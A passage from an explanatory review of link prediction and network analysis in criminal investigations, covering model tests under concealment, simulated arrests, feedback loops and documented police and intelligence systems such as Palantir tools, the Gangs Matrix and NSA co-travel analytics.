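| Hamburg cell, 2001 | 12 | 0.892 | 0.854 (0.122) | 0.874 (0.086) |
| Christmas Eve bombings, 2000 | 14 | 0.578 | 0.675 (0.179) | 0.719 (0.160) |
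| Bali bombing, 2002 | 15 | 0.878 | 0.917 (0.077) | 0.881 (0.118) |
| London gang, 2005–2009 | 50 | 0.693 | 0.726 (0.043) | 0.712 (0.071) |

The ERGM did better than Adamic-Adar on four of the six networks. Switching to degree-biased hiding raised the ERGM's average on three networks and lowered it on the other three. Every change was smaller than its standard error, so the experiment found no clear effect.

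Individual trials varied a great deal. On the 2005 Bali network, the average was 0.84, but the standard deviation was 0.225, so at least one of the ten trials must have scored below 0.63. Each trial had so few hidden ties that ranking one or two pairs differently can change the score substantially. An investigator has only one file, so they cannot average out this variation.

The stable averages are weak evidence that an ERGM can handle real concealment. Bi, Deng and colleagues found that the ties of well-connected people are generally the easiest to predict, so hiding more of those ties may make the test easier. This differs from the case of a boss who never uses a phone and so appears in the file as someone with few contacts. It is also unclear which model produced these results, because Boudourides describes one that accounts for differences in people's degrees, but the heading of the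 results table lists only ties and shared contacts.

Calderoni and colleagues tested the effect of gaps by adding invented ties to the Montagna networks and measuring how much the scores changed. On the phone network, adding 15% more ties changed the preferential attachment scores by 23% to 30% overall. They chose the added ties based on shared contacts or at random, so this experiment does not cover deliberate concealment either.

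### How biased gaps distort a model

Januar and colleagues used the same six networks to test whether an ERGM's weights stay about the same when data are missing. They fitted a model to each complete network, then removed 10%, 35% or 60% of the information about pairs, using four patterns of gaps, and fitted the model again. They marked the gaps as unknown in half the runs and as "no tie" in the other half, which is in effect how gaps appear in a police file. With 50 repetitions of each combination, this produced 7,200 incomplete networks.

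The models generally underestimated clustering when the gaps were concentrated on particular people and groups. They did so even with only 10% of the information missing, and even when the pattern of gaps was unrelated to who was tied to whom. Filling the gaps with "no tie" often made the models easier to fit, but it pushed the weights towards zero, especially when much was missing, and made the estimates look more certain than they were. Including facts such as age and arrests helped the London model fit reliably but did not remove the bias.

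In a further experiment on the 2005 Bali network, Januar and colleagues isolated the effect of concealment by removing 35% of the information and varying whether ties or non-ties were more likely to go missing. When both were equally likely, the estimates of clustering centred on the true value. The model severely underestimated clustering at the strongest setting, where the odds of going missing were about 2.7 times higher for a tie than for a non-tie. It overestimated clustering when non-ties were more likely to go missing.

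Every score that predicts ties from shared contacts relies on clustering. If conspirators hide their ties to each other, the recorded network will be less clustered than the real one, and an analyst who fits a model to it will give shared contacts too little weight. Hidden ties might partly explain the low clustering of the Montagna phone calls, though two-person calls produce few triangles anyway.

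Hiding the ties of well-connected people had a more abrupt effect. As soon as their ties became more likely to go missing than other people's, the recorded network switched from looking highly centralised to decentralised. If a leader hides their ties well, police could therefore wrongly conclude that the group has no leader.

### Predicting groups when gaps come together

When police miss a meeting, they miss every tie it would have shown, which is one reason to predict whole groups as well as pairs. The simplest approach is to average the scores of all the pairs in a group, so three people whose pairs have 3, 2 and 1 common neighbours would score 2. An analyst can average ERGM probabilities in the same way.

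A group of three moderately likely pairs can have the same average as a group with one very likely pair and a stranger. CHESHIRE, the neural network that Boudourides tested, evaluates the members together. It turns the list of each person's recorded groups into a vector, adjusts each vector using those of the other people in the candidate group, and combines the results into one score. The false groups in the test were random sets of people, so the results do not show whether CHESHIRE can reject a plausible set of associates who never worked together.

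Missing ties also break up the groups that the method learns from. Every member of a group must have a recorded tie to every other member, so one missing tie turns a group of four into two overlapping groups of three.

### People missing from the file

Boudourides, Januar and colleagues, and Calderoni and colleagues all assume that the file names everyone in the network. Calderoni and colleagues defend this by arguing that police rarely overlook an important person in a long investigation. DNA from crime scenes can be used to check part of that assumption, because it can show that the same unidentified person was at several scenes, or that two people were at the same one.

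De Moor (2018), in *Forensic DNA databases as data sources for criminological research*, began with 73,837 known offenders in Belgian police records of burglary, violent theft, killings and sexual offences from 2010 to 2015, then added 16,092 unidentified people from the national DNA database. Two people were tied if they had committed a crime together. For comparison, De Moor also removed people at random from the combined network, repeating this 999 times for each amount removed. Betweenness here counts the shortest routes that pass through a person, not a tie.

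| Network | People | Ties | Average degree | Average betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police and DNA records | 89,929 | 69,995 | 1.56 | 3,715 |
| Police records only | 73,837 | 48,666 | 1.32 | 3,724 |
| Combined network with 15% of people removed at random | 76,440 | about 50,600 | 1.32 | 1,329 |

The DNA records increased the number of people by 22% and the number of ties by 44%. Each of the 21,329 new ties involves at least one person who was not in the police file, so link prediction on that file could not have found any of these ties. They make up 30% of the ties in the combined network.

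The unidentified people were also not a random sample. Removing 15% of people at random cut average betweenness by almost two thirds, but leaving out the unidentified people, who were 18% of the total, hardly changed it. This suggests that they are mostly at the periphery of the network, where few routes pass through them.

But the unidentified people may look peripheral only because police know so little about them, as De Moor acknowledges. A known offender's ties come from all recorded crimes of these types, while an unidentified person's come only from scenes where somebody collected usable DNA. The DNA data covered 25,492 crimes, compared with nearly 1.2 million in the police data. Some of the DNA may belong to victims, and some people may be in the data twice, once by name and once as an unknown profile. De Moor considers double counting unlikely because Belgian law requires people convicted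 of these crimes to give a sample, but that requirement would not cover anyone in the police data who was never convicted.

DNA also revealed contacts that crossed district boundaries. In a smaller comparison, De Moor linked crimes that shared offenders. In the police data, 17 of the 30 resulting chains of crimes stayed within one judicial district, compared with only 34 of 108 when DNA was included. A file that covers one district would miss parts of many of these chains.

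A few researchers have tried to find people missing from the data by studying the behaviour of known ones. In *Intuitive visualization of the intelligence for the run-down of terrorist wire-pullers*, Maeno and Ohsawa start with lists of who attended each meeting and estimate who influences whom. They then look for meetings that the estimates make improbable, since an unseen organiser could explain why those people came together. They demonstrated the method on the September 11 hijackers, but with invented meeting records, so the example does not show that it would work in an investigation.

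### How predictions change the next record

Acting on a prediction can create new bias. When an agency puts people under surveillance because of a predicted tie, it records more of their contacts and then trains its next model on the larger file.

Suppose a model predicts a tie between Ana and Davi in the five-person file. Police watch Ana and see her meet both Davi and Elena. Three unconnected pairs remain, and each now has one more common neighbour. Bruno and Davi, for example, go from one common neighbour to two, although police have learned nothing new about Bruno. Everything in the file is true, but another group with just as many hidden ties, whom nobody watched, would keep its old scores and drop in the ranking.

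The people in the file can affect the scores as well, by changing their visible ties to make themselves look less connected.

The evidence for such a loop in policing data comes from research on places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. The officer chooses at random, with the probability of visiting each neighbourhood proportional to the number of crimes already recorded there, and any crime the officer finds goes into the record.

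If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the officer never learns that the rates are equal. If each starts with one recorded crime, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, from all in one neighbourhood to all in the other. If the rates are 10% and 11%, almost all patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with the higher rate. An officer who chose neighbourhoods by tossing a fair coin would learn the true rates.

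Ensign and colleagues also describe a 2016 simulation in which Lum and Isaac applied the commercial system PredPol to drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac used police records and an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. As simulated patrols added crimes to the record, the predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use and kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

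Both results come from models, and neither involves ties between people. The same feedback loop would arise in a network if an agency chose whom to watch by counting recorded ties and saw new ties only among the people it watched. Real analysts have other sources, which should weaken the loop. In the neighbourhood model, crime reports from residents reduce the runaway effect but don't remove it. A unit investigating a conspiracy gets fewer such reports, because a private meeting between two traffickers usually has no victim or witness who would call the police.

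## How predicted ties change the choice of targets

Police cannot watch or arrest everyone in a large file, so analysts often rank people by their position in the network, and police start with those ranked highest. Adding predicted ties changes those positions. The new ranking may be better overall, but someone can rank higher because of a tie that does not exist.

Nearly all the evidence on how predicted ties change the choice of targets comes from simulations. A researcher takes a recorded network, deletes people in order of rank as if police had arrested them, and measures how quickly the rest breaks apart. Researchers call this disruption.

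### Measuring importance and damage

Centrality is any measure of how important a person's position in the network is. The two most common kinds are degree and betweenness, the count of shortest routes that pass through a person. For person $i$, betweenness is

$$C_B(i)=\sum_{s,t}\frac{\sigma(s,t\mid i)}{\sigma(s,t)}$$

Here $\sigma(s,t)$ is the number of shortest routes between $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma(s,t\mid i)$ is the number of those that include $i$. The sum covers every pair of people other than $i$. If a pair has two shortest routes and only one includes $i$, that pair adds a half to the sum.

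Degree and betweenness can rank the same person very differently. Suppose a broker has one contact in each of two gangs of ten, and the gangs have no other connection. The broker has a degree of only 2 but a betweenness of 100, because all 100 pairs with one person from each gang are connected only through the broker.

Researchers usually measure damage by the size of the largest connected component, which is the largest set of people who can all reach each other through chains of ties. If it shrinks from 100 people to 30, most of the group can no longer pass messages to each other along the recorded ties. A smaller component doesn't necessarily mean less crime, because 30 people may be enough to run a smuggling route.

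### A five-person example

*Efficient network disintegration under incomplete information* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the effect of predictions with five people, A to E. They have seven real ties: A–E, B–C, B–D, B–E, C–D, C–E and D–E. The record contains only the first four. A prediction method adds A–D, C–E and D–E. C–E and D–E are real, A–D is false, and C–D stays hidden.

Tan and colleagues rank people by degree only. The table also gives the betweenness that follows from the same ties.

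| Person | Degree on record | Degree with predictions | True degree | Betweenness on record | Betweenness with predictions | True betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

B ranks first by both measures on the record, but B's true betweenness is zero. Arresting B would leave the other four connected, because C, D and E all know each other and A knows E. The ties among C, D and E are missing from the record, so the arrest looks like an excellent move that would isolate C and D and leave only A and E in contact.

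With the predictions added, E ranks first. Arresting E would in fact cut A off from the others, and no other single arrest would split this group. The predictions therefore improve the choice of target even though one of them is false.

The false tie raises A's degree from 1 to 2. On the map, A now looks as well connected as C, who actually has three ties. The false tie also hides the benefit of arresting E, since the map shows that A could still reach the others through D.

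A real prediction would be less tidy than this example. Tan and colleagues used resource allocation in their experiments, which would give A–D a score of zero on this record because A and D share no contact. The method would rank A–B first, which is also false, followed by C–D, C–E and D–E with equal scores. A–B would give B a fourth tie, so after three predictions E could at most have as many ties as B.

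### How much predictions help

For their main experiments, Tan and colleagues generated artificial networks in which a few nodes have very many ties and most have few. They hid some of the ties, added predicted ones, ranked the nodes by degree and removed them from the true network in that order. They counted the network as collapsed once the average squared degree fell below twice the average degree, and considered a ranking better if it collapsed the network with fewer removals.

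The best number of predicted ties to add depended on how many ties were missing. Tan and colleagues give this number as a ratio to the recorded ties, and the table converts it to a count for a network with 100 true ties.

| Ties missing | Recorded ties | Hidden ties | Best number of predicted ties to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10 | about 77 |
| 30% | 70 | 30 | about 39 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 5 |
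| 70% | 30 | 70 | 0 |

Surprisingly, predictions helped most in the first row, where only 10 ties were hidden and at least 67 of the 77 added ties must therefore be false. When fewer than about 24% of ties were missing, the ranking with predictions even did better than one based on the complete network.

Tan and colleagues call this the "comic effect", because the altered network resembles a caricature that exaggerates the main features of a face. Well-connected nodes, or hubs, share contacts with many others, so they probably receive most of the predicted ties, true or false. This makes the hubs easier to identify, but it isn't evidence that any particular predicted tie exists.

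Beating complete information is also less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison was with a ranking by degree, which is not the best use of a complete network. An analyst who knew every tie could rank people by betweenness, or simulate each removal to see which did the most damage.

The benefit disappeared when about 60% of ties were missing, and at 70%, adding predicted ties made the ranking worse. Too few ties remained to predict the missing ones accurately.

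Tan and colleagues also tested four real networks: political blogs, US airports, a Florida food web and jazz musicians. In all four, choosing targets with predicted ties could work better than choosing them with complete information. In the blog network, this was true even when predicted ties outnumbered recorded ones by more than two to one. None of the networks was criminal. All four had high clustering, so the results are more relevant to records of meetings than to records of phone calls.

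An agency would also struggle to choose how many ties to add, because it does not know how many are missing. Tan and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest adding a small number when a moderate share is missing.

In their 2015 experiment, Budur and colleagues instead kept only the recorded ties and weighted each one by the probability their classifier gave it. They then ranked everyone with PageRank, which gives people a high score if their contacts also have high scores.

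Removing people in this order shrank the largest component much faster than removing those with the highest degrees. But removing people by ordinary PageRank, without any predictions, shrank it about as fast. The weights made a clear difference only to the network's diameter, which is the longest of the shortest routes between any two people. These results provide little evidence that the predictions improved the choice of targets.

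Budur and colleagues called the weighted score a "suspiciousness index" and proposed using it to decide whom to watch more closely. The name is misleading because the score depends on a person's position in the network, and the classifier behind the weights relied mainly on how many ties each person had. An accountant with many clients on the list could score highly without having done anything suspicious.

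### Missing people and wrong ties

*Garbage in garbage out* (Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte, 2025) tested how bad data affect the choice of targets in four criminal and terrorist networks. It compared nine ways of ranking people, including degree, betweenness, PageRank and FINDER, a neural network trained to find the people whose removal would most damage the network.

The last column of the table shows how far ties concentrate on one person. It would be 1 if one person had a tie to everyone else and there were no other ties, and 0 if everyone had the same number of ties.

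| Network | People | Ties | Centralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| London youth gang | 54 | 315 | 0.26 |
| 'Ndrangheta mafia group | 139 | 1,470 | 0.37 |
| Madrid train bombers | 17 | 63 | 0.54 |
| New York cocaine ring | 28 | 40 | 0.84 |

Yeung and colleagues plotted the size of the largest component as they removed people, and measured the area under this curve, which is unrelated to the AUROC. A smaller area means that the network collapsed faster. With complete data, the area averaged over the nine methods was 0.108 for the cocaine ring and 0.332 for the mafia group. The cocaine ring depended heavily on one person, while the mafia group had many people who could replace each other.

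They then deleted people at random and ranked the rest, repeating this 1,000 times for each method and level of missing data. Deleting 20% of the people severely weakened even the leading methods. On the mafia network, they estimated that this increased the area by about 0.14, a large change relative to the starting value of 0.332. Yeung and colleagues concluded that police would need nearly complete knowledge of the gang and the mafia group to dismantle them effectively.

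Tan and colleagues got a more hopeful result, but they hid only ties and assumed that the attacker knew about everyone in the network. The two results are compatible because link prediction cannot restore missing people.

Wrong ties mattered much less. In a separate experiment, Yeung and colleagues kept everyone in the network but added, deleted or redirected some of their ties. Changing one tie per affected person made little difference to how quickly the network collapsed. Changing two ties for everyone raised the measure by about 0.06 in the cocaine network but only 0.006 in the gang network. People in the cocaine network have 2.9 ties on average and gang members have 11.7, so the same two changes affected a much larger share of the cocaine network's ties.

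Unlike these random errors, a prediction method's errors are systematic. If it keeps predicting ties between people who already have many, its mistakes will be concentrated on the same few people. The experiment does not show how much that would matter.

Yeung and colleagues also simulated a leader who tries to hide. The leader drops the tie to their best-connected contact, who then forms new ties to some of the leader's other contacts. The leader's degree falls, but messages still get through. Repeating this eight times, with at least six changes each time, made the two centralised networks considerably harder to break up. Doing it once or twice had no effect, and the already decentralised networks barely changed.

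Link prediction might help against this trick. The leader and the dropped contact end up sharing several contacts, so a common-neighbours score would rank their missing tie highly. Yeung and colleagues did not test this, and a leader who knew about such scores could hide in a different way.

### An error that affects only one person

A false tie can seriously harm someone without making the campaign less effective. Suppose 20 people on the edge of a gang have three ties each, and a false prediction gives one of them a fourth, so police arrest that person instead of one of the other 19. The gang loses one peripheral contact either way, so the simulation shows no loss of effectiveness, even though the person arrested may have had nothing to do with the gang.

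With 10% of ties missing, Tan and colleagues' best setting added at least 67 false ties for every 100 true ones, and each false tie appears on two people's records. A police unit using the same method could choose better targets on average while filling its files with accusations that are mostly wrong.

Neither Tan and colleagues nor Yeung and colleagues measured how often people rose in the ranking by mistake. An agency could check its own list by ranking everyone with and without the predicted ties. If someone reaches the top only when the predicted ties are included, an officer could look for independent evidence before doing anything else.

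### Simulated arrests in a Sicilian Mafia case

Two studies simulated arrests in the Montagna case, whose records of meetings and phone calls Calderoni and colleagues used to test link prediction. Neither added predicted ties, but they show how much a ranking can affect the result and what sort of people it selects.

In *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, Cavallaro, Ficara and colleagues (2020) ranked people by degree, betweenness, Katz centrality and collective influence, which combines a person's degree with the degrees of people a set distance away. They removed people one at a time or, to imitate raids, in blocks of five, and updated the ranking after each step. Betweenness worked best. Removing the top 5%, or about five people, cut the largest component by up to 70%.

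Raids generally did no better than single arrests. Cavallaro and colleagues attribute this to their data, which give one fixed picture of the network. In the simulation, nobody replaces an arrested boss or finds a new messenger, so it makes little difference whether the next arrest comes the same night or a year later. The 70% therefore measures the damage before anyone reacts to the arrests.

Jia, De Meo and colleagues (2024), in *Network disruption via continuous batch removal*, merged the meetings and phone calls into one network of 134 people and 320 ties. Besides testing existing rankings, they tried every possible group of targets at each step and chose the one that shrank the largest component most. For raids on four people, this took about three and a half hours of computing. A faster version, which searched only among people with high betweenness or high degree and people whose removal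 would split the network, took less than half a second.

The figures below are the average share of the network still in the largest component while the first 20% of people were being removed, so lower is better.

| People removed at a time | Highest degree | Highest betweenness | Search of all groups | Search of a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
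| 3 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Only results within the same row can be compared fairly. With larger raids, Jia and colleagues measured the network less often and skipped the moments when it was still nearly whole, which lowers the average. In each row, choosing targets by betweenness did better than choosing them by degree, and searching for the best group did better still, though for single arrests the search gained almost nothing over betweenness.

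Most of the people in these networks were not mafiosi. Jia and colleagues classify 99 of the 134 as belonging to no mafia family, and only 13 as leaders. Cavallaro and colleagues say they included everyone in the investigation records, such as a baker or fruit seller who had spoken to a member by phone.

In the phone network, the people ranked ninth and tenth by betweenness were close to the gang but not affiliated with it, according to Cavallaro and colleagues. When Jia and colleagues searched for the best people to remove, three at a time, five of the first six targets were family members with leadership roles. The next three had neither a family nor a leadership role. Removing them would do the most damage to what was left of the network, but that is not evidence that they had committed a crime.

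The two studies also seem to disagree about some people's roles. If they number people the same way, as they appear to, person 29 is a gang member in the 2020 study but has no family or leadership role in the 2024 one, and persons 47 and 61 are ordinary members in the first and leaders in the second. The claim that centrality finds the leaders depends on these labels.

A predicted tie could easily change such a list. People in the phone network have 2.48 ties on average, so two false ties would put a shopkeeper who had called only one suspect above the average. Betweenness can change even more abruptly, because a single false tie between two separate groups would make the people at each end look like brokers.

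### Networks that reorganise

Arrests also change how the remaining people behave. Da Cunha and Gonçalves point out that researchers can treat a criminal network as fixed only if police strike again before it recovers. They could not estimate the recovery time for the Brazilian police network because they had only one snapshot.

Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, combined Dutch police intelligence with a simulation in which the network could recover. They found that a criminal network might become "stronger" after targeted attacks. But a network that reorganises to work more efficiently also becomes less secure, which gives police new opportunities. They recommended intervening early, before a group has organised itself to withstand arrests, and expected successful disruption to take a long time.

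The choice of target still matters when a network adapts. Bright, Greenhill and colleagues (2017), in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations*, compared five targeting strategies against random arrests, with and without adaptation. Three strategies used network position, and two targeted people who had money or the chemicals needed to make drugs. Removing the people with the highest betweenness disrupted the network in the fewest steps.

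*The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) presents the most detailed recent model. It starts from Dutch police intelligence covering 2009 to 2023. Excluding people with unknown roles left a network of 295 people and 603 ties. Each person had up to nine roles, such as trader or electrician, and tended to have ties to people with different roles.

In the model, each person repeatedly decides whether to take part in crime and whom to have ties with. Crime requires a team with a full set of roles. If $n$ possible teams surround a person and everyone in $m$ of them is active, the person's payoff from crime is

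$$\pi=b\,m-c\,n$$

where $b$ is the benefit from each active team and $c$ is the cost of being visible to each possible one. Someone who stays out of crime gets zero. People usually choose the option with the higher payoff but sometimes make mistakes.

The researchers adjusted the model until its networks resembled the Dutch one, which gave a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.11. They then simulated arrests by cutting people off from the network, and social reintegration by giving people new random ties. They also tested turning criminals into informants who no longer took part in crime. Afterwards, people could form new ties only with contacts of their contacts.

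Arresting people with high betweenness was among the most effective strategies at first, reducing both crime and the number of ties, but the effect faded. Across the simulations, the share of people active in crime rose or fell by up to 50% from its starting level. In some runs, crime increased while the number of ties fell, which the researchers call "criminal opacity amplification". The results for informants are harder to interpret because the paper lists recruiting people with many ties among the best strategies but also reports that random recruitment worked best.

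The model's assumptions make recovery likely. With a ratio of 0.11, crime is worthwhile for anyone with more than about one in nine of their possible teams active. When fitting the model, the researchers also assumed that everyone in the police data was an active criminal, which probably helped to produce such a low cost. Recovery might be harder in a model fitted to a population with more innocent people.

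The University of Amsterdam's announcement of the study, *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (December 2025), says the model reproduces patterns in the real intelligence data. That is true of the network's structure, but the arrests and their effects were only simulated, so the study does not show that any Dutch operation increased crime. It recommends continuing to monitor a network after each intervention instead of relying on one large crackdown.

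The best targets can depend on which outcome is measured. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated a darknet drug market using records of 16,847 exchanges among 7,295 users, and counted the drug deals that each strategy deterred. Removing the most central users worked well on a large scale. When police could reach only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals was more effective, which a ranking designed to break up the largest component would not have shown.

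Evidence from real arrests is scarce. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated strategies with actual arrests by the Brazilian Federal Police on a dark-web child abuse forum. The arrests affected the network about as much as removing users at random would have, and breaking it up completely would have required targeting about 60% of its core users.

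Reorganisation also affects the next round of predictions. If the members who remain after a crackdown cut their ties to each other and work through fewer contacts, as in the Dutch model, a new police file will contain fewer of the shared contacts that a prediction method uses. Ties from before the arrests will still be on file, and if the method treats them as current, officers may pursue partnerships that have already ended.

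## Use by police and intelligence agencies and its effects on people

Almost all results so far come from closed cases, public data or simulations. Agencies also use network data in live work, but most publicly known systems do something simpler than link prediction. Some display ties already on file, and others follow contacts outward from a suspect. A few predict unrecorded ties or rate people by their associations or behaviour, but there is little public evidence about them.

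| What the tool does | Documented examples | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Displays recorded ties and facts | Police data platforms in England, London's Gangs Matrix, a US immigration tool | Contracts, a regulator's findings, some impact assessments |
| Follows contacts outward | Phone-record searches by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Official reports, including an oversight board's |
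| Predicts unrecorded ties | NSA tools that look for phones travelling together | A leaked survey from 2012, with no accuracy figures |
| Rates people | The NSA's SKYNET program, Chicago's Strategic Subject List | Leaked test results for SKYNET, an outside evaluation of the Chicago list |

None of this evidence includes a count of how many predicted ties turned out to be real.

### Police data platforms in England

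Palantir, a US software company, sells Foundry, a platform that combines records from separate databases. Bedfordshire Police began a trial of it called Project Nectar. In July 2025, ROCU, the network of regional units that investigate organised crime, announced that its East Midlands unit would test it too. Officers would get a "single, unified view" of data they traditionally gather by hand, and AI would summarise and translate material for them.

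According to documents behind Liberty Investigates' *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*, Nectar draws on data from nine forces and combines crime records with other sources, such as financial information, to create profiles of individuals. An officer might notice that two profiles share an address, but these descriptions do not mention scoring pairs of people who have no recorded tie. ROCU referred to "machine learning processes" without explaining what they would predict, so the public cannot tell whether the trial includes link prediction.

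Colbert and Chowdhury (2026), in *Palantir*, an investigation for the campaign group Good Law Project, found that six police forces had processed data with Palantir's software and had spent £7.8 million since 2023. They also report that internal Bedfordshire memos recorded a "medium risk" of processing data for purposes that were not proportionate or necessary.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses Palantir to monitor its own staff. According to Colbert and Chowdhury, the impact assessment for the project covers data on political opinions, health and sex life. The Met had not finished the ethical review and was still developing its criteria for accuracy and bias. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) also found gaps in how the Met had consulted staff.

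A larger deal, worth £50 million over two years, would have automated intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. The mayor's policing office refused to approve it in May 2026. Palantir sued, and the two sides settled in October. The office said its concerns had been procurement rules, governance and value for money (Prinsley, 2026, *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir's 'values'*). Palantir can still bid again. On 2 December 2026, the head of Palantir UK told a London Assembly committee that the Met was running a pilot on "integrity problems" within the force (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*). The pilot that both sides acknowledge therefore concerns police officers rather than criminal networks.

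Colbert and Chowdhury describe a national proposal to share intelligence among 50 law enforcement agencies. It would cost £75 million to £250 million over five years and could use Foundry. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that tools under development with Palantir would let investigators use AI to analyse data from mobile phones. Merging the agencies' records would make link prediction easier to run, but it would also add many more unconnected pairs, making precision harder to achieve.

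### London's Gangs Matrix

The Gangs Matrix, which dated from 2012, was a Metropolitan Police database of intelligence on alleged gang members. It did not predict links, but it shows what can happen to people when police record their associations badly.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix database in 2018 (ICO, *Metropolitan Police Gangs Matrix*). It ordered the Met to distinguish clearly between victims of crime and offenders, which the Matrix did not always do. In a statement on the order, the ICO said people must know that inclusion would not damage their chances of getting housing or a job.

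The regulator also found that the Met had kept monitoring people after intelligence showed they were no longer active in gangs. For several years, nobody had effectively overseen or audited the data. The Met later removed 374 people from the Matrix, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*. ITPro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix* reports that 78% of the people on it were black. The Met stopped using the Matrix in 2024.

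Link prediction could spread errors like these. Someone whom a gang has attacked several times may have recorded ties to many of its members. If the file does not mark that person as a victim, a common-neighbours score will predict ties to the rest of the gang, as it would for any other associate.

### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a Palantir tool called ELITE. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, lists it in its *AI Use Case Inventory* as software that extracts addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants. Leaked internal ICE material describes much broader capabilities. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, summarise reports that ELITE can show potential deportation targets on a map, produce a dossier on each person and give a confidence score for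 their current address.

DHS decided that ELITE was not a "high-impact" system, a classification that would have brought stricter oversight. It reasoned that the tool's outputs are not a principal basis for legally significant decisions. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that DHS first presumed 49 of its 238 systems to be high-impact and then reclassified them in this way. But Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues cite sworn testimony and press reports that officers also use ELITE to find "target rich" areas. If officers choose a street from the map, the tool affects everyone they stop there, including neighbours who were never in the database.

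The address score predicts a link between a person and a place rather than between two people, but it can still cast suspicion on someone else. If a man moved out two years ago, officers acting on his old address will find whoever lives there now.

Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, reports that ICE wants to add commercial records to a Palantir system. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, found that some new employees could use ELITE before they had passed background checks, and that the government had never published the privacy assessment the law required. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, reports that in October 2026 ICE cancelled a competition for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the system to Foundry. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note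 that ELITE's accuracy, exact data sources and safeguards for human review are still not public. None of these accounts shows ELITE predicting ties between people.

### Following contacts outward

Contact chaining starts from one phone number and collects every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those. NSA's *UFA Civil Liberties and Privacy Report* calls these one-hop and two-hop results. In the five-person file, one hop from Ana reaches Bruno and Carla, and a second reaches Davi, while Elena is three hops away.

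Contact chaining follows recorded contacts between phone numbers and does not predict hidden ties, but it quickly reaches people whom nobody suspects. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, two hops from one suspect would reach 10,000 numbers.

The NSA collected US phone records in bulk and searched them until Congress ended the practice in 2015. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, had judged the programme to be of "only limited value" and recommended ending it. Under the narrower replacement, the agency could obtain records up to two hops from an approved search term. Even so, the number of call records it collected (not the number of people affected) reached hundreds of millions in each of 2016 and 2017, from 40 court orders a year, according to Landau and Lubin (2020).

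In June 2018, the NSA announced that it had deleted three years of these records because of "technical irregularities", and later decided not to seek the programme's renewal. FCW reports that some first-hop records supplied by phone companies wrongly showed one number in contact with another. As a result, the agency received the second-hop records of people with no connection to the suspect. A false predicted tie would cause the same problem if an analyst used it as a link in a chain of contacts.

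### Inferring ties from shared travel

The NSA's *Summary of DNR and DNI Co-Travel Analytics* (2012), an internal survey that became public in December 2013, describes the closest publicly known equivalent to link prediction in operational use. It covers about a dozen tools for finding phones that travel together, since two people who are repeatedly in the same places at the same times may know each other even if they never call.

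One tool, CHALKFUN, was already available on analysts' desktops. It listed when and where a target's phone had connected to the network, then searched for other phones seen at the same network locations within about an hour. Another tool, still under development, scored pairs of phones. It gave a pair one point for each location where both phones appeared within an hour of each other, and half a point if they appeared one to two hours apart. This score is similar to a count of common neighbours, but it uses shared places instead of shared contacts.

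Commuters on the same train would also score highly. The NSA recognised the difference between incidental travel and travel by people with a real relationship, but it warned analysts against discarding matches that seemed incidental, because the people might have an unknown relationship. It expected one tool to return so many candidates that analysts might look only at the top 10 or 100. Another tool removed pairs that could not reasonably have reached the same place within ten minutes of each other.

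Australia's signals intelligence agency tried comparing whole routes instead of meeting places, using 16 billion phone location records from a terrorism case. This found more candidates, but the NSA does not report how many of them had travelled with a target. The Australians also planned to look for phones switched off just before two routes converged. This would help detect people who deliberately hide their meetings, but a phone with a flat battery would look the same.

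The tools were at very different stages. The NSA had tested one only on invented data, and no operational analyst had validated the results of another. The survey gives no error rates. It suggests that an independent organisation could test all the tools on the same dataset with known answers, but there is no public record of such a test.

### SKYNET

*SKYNET* (2012), a top-secret NSA presentation from June of that year, describes a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. The program rated phones by how closely their use resembled that of known couriers, but did not predict who knew whom. Analysts looked for "different people using phones in similar ways" without following calls from known suspects.

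Analysts had seven phones known to belong to couriers. They set one aside, trained a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) to distinguish the other six from ordinary phones, and checked how highly it scored the one they had set aside. They repeated this for each phone, using 100,000 random phones for comparison and assuming that none belonged to a courier.

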